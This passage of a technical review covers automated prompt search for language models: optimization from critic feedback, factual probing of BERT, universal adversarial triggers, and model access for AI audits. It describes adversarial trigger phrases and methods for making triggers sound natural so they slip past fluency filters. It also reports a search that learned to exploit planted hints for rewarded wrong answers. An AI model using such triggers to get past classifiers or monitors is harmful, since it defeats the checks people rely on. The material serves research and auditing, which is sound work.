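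- **No training data.** Simply asking Claude to improve the prompt helped on the science questions and the arithmetic, though criticism of actual answers did better on the arithmetic.

In another test, the search ran for 100 steps on 30 questions. Gradient training on so few examples would normally overfit, but accuracy on the training questions barely changed after the first ten steps. When the training answers were false, the search never found a prompt that made the model produce them. For the science questions, the false answer was always the option after the correct one, a rule that a prompt could state in one sentence.

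Melcer and colleagues conclude that the criticism mostly leads to general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers short enough to finish, or not giving up. A false correction can produce such advice as easily as a true one. The gains come early because a current model can write most of this advice into the first revision.

One prompt for the logic puzzles did especially well because of a false statement. The right answer to some puzzles is "unknown", but Claude gave that answer too often. A critic that had misjudged one of those puzzles wrote that the logic puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt told Claude never to accept "unknown" prematurely. This instruction corrected Claude's overuse of "unknown". When the critic was given the true answers, it gave milder advice, which Claude often didn't follow.

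The experiments can rule out large effects better than small ones. Comparisons without testing of new prompts had 30 runs per condition and a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, while those with testing had only five runs and a 12% chance. All the results come from one model.

Later results suggest that a search can learn a false target under some conditions. Biddulph and Carroll added hints pointing to wrong answers to half of a set of multiple-choice questions, and rewarded the model for giving those answers. GEPA's prompts came to describe how to find and use the hints. The hints were visible in the questions, unlike the false answers in Melcer and colleagues' test, and in most runs Biddulph and Carroll had told the critic to look for loopholes.

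### What words add to a score

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a prompt fails because it lacks one of 1,000 possible formatting rules. Ten scores can distinguish at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases, so even the best possible search needs about ten runs. Trying one rule at a time takes about 500 on average. An error message that shows the expected format identifies the missing rule in one run.

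*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) makes part of this argument precise. If the score can be worked out from the feedback, learning from the feedback is no harder than learning from the score, by the paper's measure of difficulty. It can be much easier if the feedback also reveals what to do. But the theorem concerns the information in the feedback, and a critic that sees only a wrong answer and a zero has no more information about the task than the score provides, apart from its own knowledge and guesses.

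*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares itemized feedback with a single score, using an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 revised its two prompts with GEPA. In the standard setup, the feedback listed separately whether links worked, whether sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims. The resulting prompts raised the score on new topics by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Lumer and colleagues replaced the list with one overall number, the score on new topics fell by 0.021. Each figure averages only two prompt searches, but the list seems to have made the improvement carry over to new topics.

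In the main experiment, GEPA used 240 runs and raised the agent's score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781. Two further searches gained 0.130 and 0.112. The gain came from instructions to give the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, and check that the page supports it. The new prompts also made the agent read more, which increased the tokens per query by about a third.

### When criticism misleads

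Nearly half of the agent's winning prompts consisted of answers to training questions, which GPT-5.5 had copied in. These answers did not help even on the questions they came from, where the agent gained 0.090, about as much as on new topics. When Lumer and colleagues removed them, the gain on 100 tasks fell from 0.083 to 0.047, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A critic can also mistake the details of one failure for a general problem. In one of ProTeGi's tasks, the model had to flag messages that tried to get around a chatbot's rules. After the model missed one message, the revised prompt instructed it to flag messages on the same topic, which is a different task. In another case, "Yes" meant that a statement was a lie in the original prompt, but that it was true in the revision.

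Testing catches such mistakes, but not if the test set is small. GEPA produced the overfitted prompts in *MAGE*. With so few training examples, a cluster of similar failures dominated what the critic read and pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A standard step-by-step prompt, used without any search, scored 70.0%, higher than the original prompt and every prompt from the searches that used criticism.

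A partly correct diagnosis may be worse than none. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked agents to recognize that an attempt had failed, find the step that caused the failure, and explain the cause. Agents that got all three right were significantly more likely to avoid the same failure later. Agents that found the right step but did not explain the cause correctly were less likely to avoid it.

Some newer methods give the critic more evidence. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) has an agent analyse a large, fixed collection of attempts and revise the prompt once, so a single odd failure should have less influence. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), the agent keeps notes on what has worked. On competition mathematics, it noted that adding subject-specific advice helped on training problems but hurt on validation problems, and it spent the rest of the search deleting text. The prompt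 it finally chose scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of four answers.

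## What a successful or failed search shows about a model

Petroni and colleagues called their LAMA scores a lower bound on what BERT knows. On this reasoning, the model must have stored any fact that some prompt brings out, but if no prompt does, the search may have been too weak. Both steps need checking, because a prompt can itself supply information, and a search can fail for reasons other than being too weak.

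### Right answers the model may not have stored

A prompt found by search can carry information from the hundreds of training facts used to find it, whereas someone writing a prompt by hand usually knows only the relation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how many LAMA facts they could predict from AutoPrompt's training facts without a language model. Always giving the most common training answer for a relation got 17.3% right. A naive Bayes classifier, which also counts which words in a subject's name go with which answer, got 24.6%. It reached 62.0% for products and their manufacturers, since a name like "Chevrolet Impala" contains the answer. It also learned that a subject with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

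Zhong and colleagues had also built a search method of their own, OptiPrompt, which trains a soft prompt for each relation. Its prompts got 48.6% of the LAMA facts right on BERT-base, more than AutoPrompt's. To find out whether such prompts exploit patterns in the training facts, the team ran both searches on two damaged versions of BERT:

- **Random model.** All the weights were random, so the network stored no facts. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced some right answers, mostly by making the network give the most common answer every time. AutoPrompt got 0%.
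- **Random embeddings.** Only the input embeddings were random, which removed what BERT had learned about individual words. Both methods found prompts that produced some right answers.

The same thing happens with the intact BERT. Given AutoPrompt's prompt for the position a person held, which contains the word "consecrated", BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues had banned answers from the training facts as trigger tokens, but "consecrated" has the same effect without being an answer. AutoPrompt's 70.4% on continents is also less impressive than it looked, because 72% of the right answers are "Antarctica". *Unnatural language processing* reports that, on the same task with a different model, a nonsense prompt containing the word "Antarctica" beat a sensible handwritten one.

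A short hard prompt can't hold much more than such hints. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 carry at most $5 \log_2 30{,}000 \approx 74$ bits. Picking one of 100 possible answers takes 6.6 bits, so the prompt could encode about 11 answers. Five soft vectors for BERT-base contain 3,840 numbers and can hold far more.

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. They called a fact easy if naive Bayes could predict it, or if either damaged BERT could after all its weights were trained on the training facts.

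| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy facts | Hard facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its gain may come from the training facts. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point gain on hard facts is better evidence that a search can uncover stored knowledge. The split between easy and hard facts is rough, though, because BERT may well have stored many of the easy ones, and a better statistical model might predict some of the hard ones.

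Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, changed the test facts instead. Their dataset, WIKI-UNI, has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every answer is equally common. With handwritten prompts, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%. The five most common correct answers for a relation covered under 8% of the facts on average, yet the five answers BERT gave most often made up 52% of its predictions.

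They also hid the subject, asking BERT to fill in both blanks in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". In more than half of the relations, the answers BERT favoured without a subject correlated above 0.6 with its answers when the subject was given. Prompts scored better on LAMA when these subject-free answers resembled the mix of answers in LAMA. When the task was to name the city where a person worked, "[S] was born in [O]" got 40.3% right, while "[S] used to work in [O]" got only 11.0%.

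Cao and colleagues go too far in concluding that better prompts only fit the dataset's answers better and don't retrieve more knowledge. In one of their examples, the handwritten prompt "[S] is [O] citizen" scored 0%, while "[S] returned to [O]" scored 43.6%. The first prompt needs an adjective to be grammatical, and in one of Zhong and colleagues' examples BERT completed it with "Danish" for a Norwegian. A prompt that calls for the name of a country fixes this fault, and it also brings the distribution of BERT's answers closer to the one in LAMA. WIKI-UNI also has a larger share of rare answers, which BERT probably saw less often in training, so some of the drop in accuracy on WIKI-UNI would have happened even if BERT hadn't been guessing.

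Most of these controls also work on a closed model. A searcher can balance the answers in the score set, fit naive Bayes to the training facts, and replace the subject with "someone". Only the damaged networks require access to the model itself.

### Facts that a search misses

A failed search is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. For "[S] is the capital of [O]", AutoPrompt found a prompt that worked far worse than the handwritten one. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) also reports that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals.

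In current models, a search limited to rewording may miss many facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in the article's direction and two reversed. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, the share they could not recall fell to 11–12%.

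Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing them did. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Someone looking for a stored fact should therefore add context or let the model reason before trying dozens of paraphrases.

The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from how the two are defined. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on at least one of two tasks, but it counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. If a model passed each question 93% of the time, independently, only $0.93^4 \approx 75\%$ of the facts would count as known.

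The marking can also count a right answer as wrong. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, suspected that this happens under strict marking when the answer takes an unexpected form. When they restricted Llama 3.1 70B to one fixed form of each name, its score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. Some of this gain could also come from the restriction ruling out wrong answers.

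Someone with access to a model's internal calculations can look for facts that the model never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers using the model's internal vectors. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in the samples. Each question had only one wording, so a different prompt might have produced some of these answers.

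Zhong and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the classifier learned from about 2,000 other questions on the same four relations and may have picked up what right answers tend to look like. Internal vectors can also add little information beyond the outputs. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to an error detector raised its score on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a second task, where the outputs alone were almost enough, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004.

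### Proving a weakness and ruling one out

A trigger that makes a classifier fail on new inputs proves that the classifier has a weakness, whether or not the trigger contains information from the data used to train it.

Failing to find a trigger proves much less than finding one. If a billion of the $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token prompts cause a failure, a tester who tries a million at random has about a 1 in 24 million chance of finding one. Random testing does give some evidence about ordinary use. If a classifier handles 3,000 randomly chosen reviews without a mistake, its error rate on such reviews is probably below 0.1%. But this estimate doesn't apply to inputs that someone has searched for.

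Without gradients, a failed search is usually even weaker evidence of robustness. Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained a news classifier on randomly edited reports, which barely protected it from their gradient search. A tester who could only try random edits could have mistaken the retrained classifier for a robust one.

But some weaknesses are easy to find without gradients. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues drew words at random and kept those that most increased a sentiment classifier's loss. One trigger, "pointless sooooo lifeless", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 11.3%, close to the 8.6% from a gradient search. On negative reviews, random search left accuracy at 20.3% and gradient search at 9.3%. Random search does well when many words cause the same error, so a failed random search is most misleading when working triggers are rare.

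### What odd tokens reveal

Unreadable prompts may seem to show that models respond best to gibberish. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute the gibberish to the way researchers set up the search. Most searches maximize the probability of the answer $a$ given the prompt $q$ and ignore how probable the prompt is as text. By Bayes' rule, the likely prompts behind an answer depend on both:

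$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$$

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tried to reconstruct general-knowledge questions from their answers, using a small Llama model. A gradient search on $P(a \mid q)$ alone, the probability of the answer given the question, often found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did, but these strings were far from fluent. Adding $P(q)$, the probability of the question itself, to the gradient search didn't fully solve this. A sampling method that started from a readable question and changed one or two tokens at a time came closest to real questions in fluency, though the answers were slightly less probable. Models therefore also respond to readable prompts, but there are far more unreadable strings for a search to find.

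Rakotonirina and colleagues analyzed 208 unreadable prompts, each of which made the open model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular piece of text. They could shorten 73% of the ten-token prompts without changing the output, by 2.6 tokens on average. The removed tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places. Many of the remaining tokens were fillers, which they could replace with unrelated tokens but not delete. The rest were keywords loosely related to the output. For example, a prompt containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ending in "they" led the model to continue "attack the body's own tissues." The substitutes that worked for keywords were often related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

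Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, in *Prompts have evil twins*, concluded instead that almost every token in an unreadable prompt seems to matter. When they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word, the model's predictions usually changed more for unreadable prompts than for natural ones. The two results are compatible, because a small shift in probabilities often leaves the most likely text unchanged, and the marker may disrupt the model more than an ordinary word would.

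The odd tokens can contain clues, but they don't explain why a prompt works. "Consecrated" makes sense only to someone who knows that many of the training answers were "bishop". To find out why the prompt works, a researcher has to look at the training facts and test the prompt with different subjects.

### Filters and natural-sounding triggers

Simple filters can catch many unreadable triggers. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, report that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in a collection of film reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. A language model can also be used to flag text to which it assigns a low probability. Someone with access to the model's internal activations can use those too, since Melamed and colleagues found that a small subset of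 them clearly separates machine-made prompts from natural ones.

These filters work less well if the search favours natural text. Song and colleagues used gradients to steer a text generator towards phrases that mislead a sentiment classifier, and excluded words that express sentiment. The trigger "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. A less natural trigger from the method of Wallace and colleagues cut it to 15.5%, so the more natural wording made the trigger less effective.

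On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2 scored the new triggers as more fluent than the real sentences, so a filter based on its scores would have rejected real text before the triggers. People were somewhat better at telling the two apart. They judged 44% of the texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for real text.

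Arockiaraj and colleagues aimed for natural triggers by allowing only certain grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and by penalizing text to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability. Their triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%, but they allowed openly negative words, as in their best-known example, "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A person who read that phrase before a glowing review might also hesitate over the label, so this is weaker evidence of a fault in the classifier than Song and colleagues' result. Arockiaraj and colleagues also didn't test their triggers on human readers or on a separate filter.

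### How much access auditors need

An AI audit is an organized check of a system for risks, often by outsiders. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors can't audit a system well if they can only send inputs and read outputs. They can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are none.

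Auditors can search more effectively when they have more access to the model. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box methods as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones, because these methods transfer prompts from an open model or estimate gradients from many queries. Auditors with gradients can also find unreadable inputs that a person would never think of. Those who can fine-tune the model can check whether a little more training brings out abilities that normal queries don't. More access can also let auditors study the model separately from the filters around it, and use the developer's documents and training data to decide where to look.

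Casper and colleagues also hope that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal vectors whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't using that information. White-box access therefore makes a clean result more convincing, but the result still isn't proof, because it is another failed search and a better classifier might succeed. Only a thorough understanding of the model's calculations would avoid this problem, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet achieved that for large models.

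The main objection is security, because auditors could leak a model's weights or a company's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** Auditors run their tests through a special API that never releases the weights. They can develop the tests on a mock model first.
- **Physical.** Auditors work at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
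- **Legal.** Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules bind the auditors, as they do in finance.

All of these options take effort. Inspectors have to travel, and a special API has to be designed carefully because some internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. But supervised access could start small, with the service described earlier, in which a provider computes gradients itself and returns only a shortlist of promising tokens. This would give auditors much of the benefit of a gradient search while revealing far less than the full gradients.

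*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit and as less risky than stronger forms of access. Black-box results also reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas the deployed system's filters might block a failure found on the bare model. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want more access when an audit calls for more scrutiny. The disagreement is mostly about when the extra evidence is worth the risk and expense.

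In January 2024, all the outside audits of leading models that Casper and colleagues knew of had been black-box. They thought companies had little reason to offer more access unless the law required it, since a thorough audit can expose faults and create liability. In late 2026, an auditor with only an ordinary customer account has even less access in some respects. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which Casper and colleagues had cited as an example of letting outsiders work with a model's weights without seeing them.

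An audit with weak access can do harm if the public takes "no failures found" to mean "no failures". Casper and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state the auditors' access and methods. For a prompt search, the report should include the number of queries, whether gradients were available, and whether the same search could find a weakness the auditors had planted.
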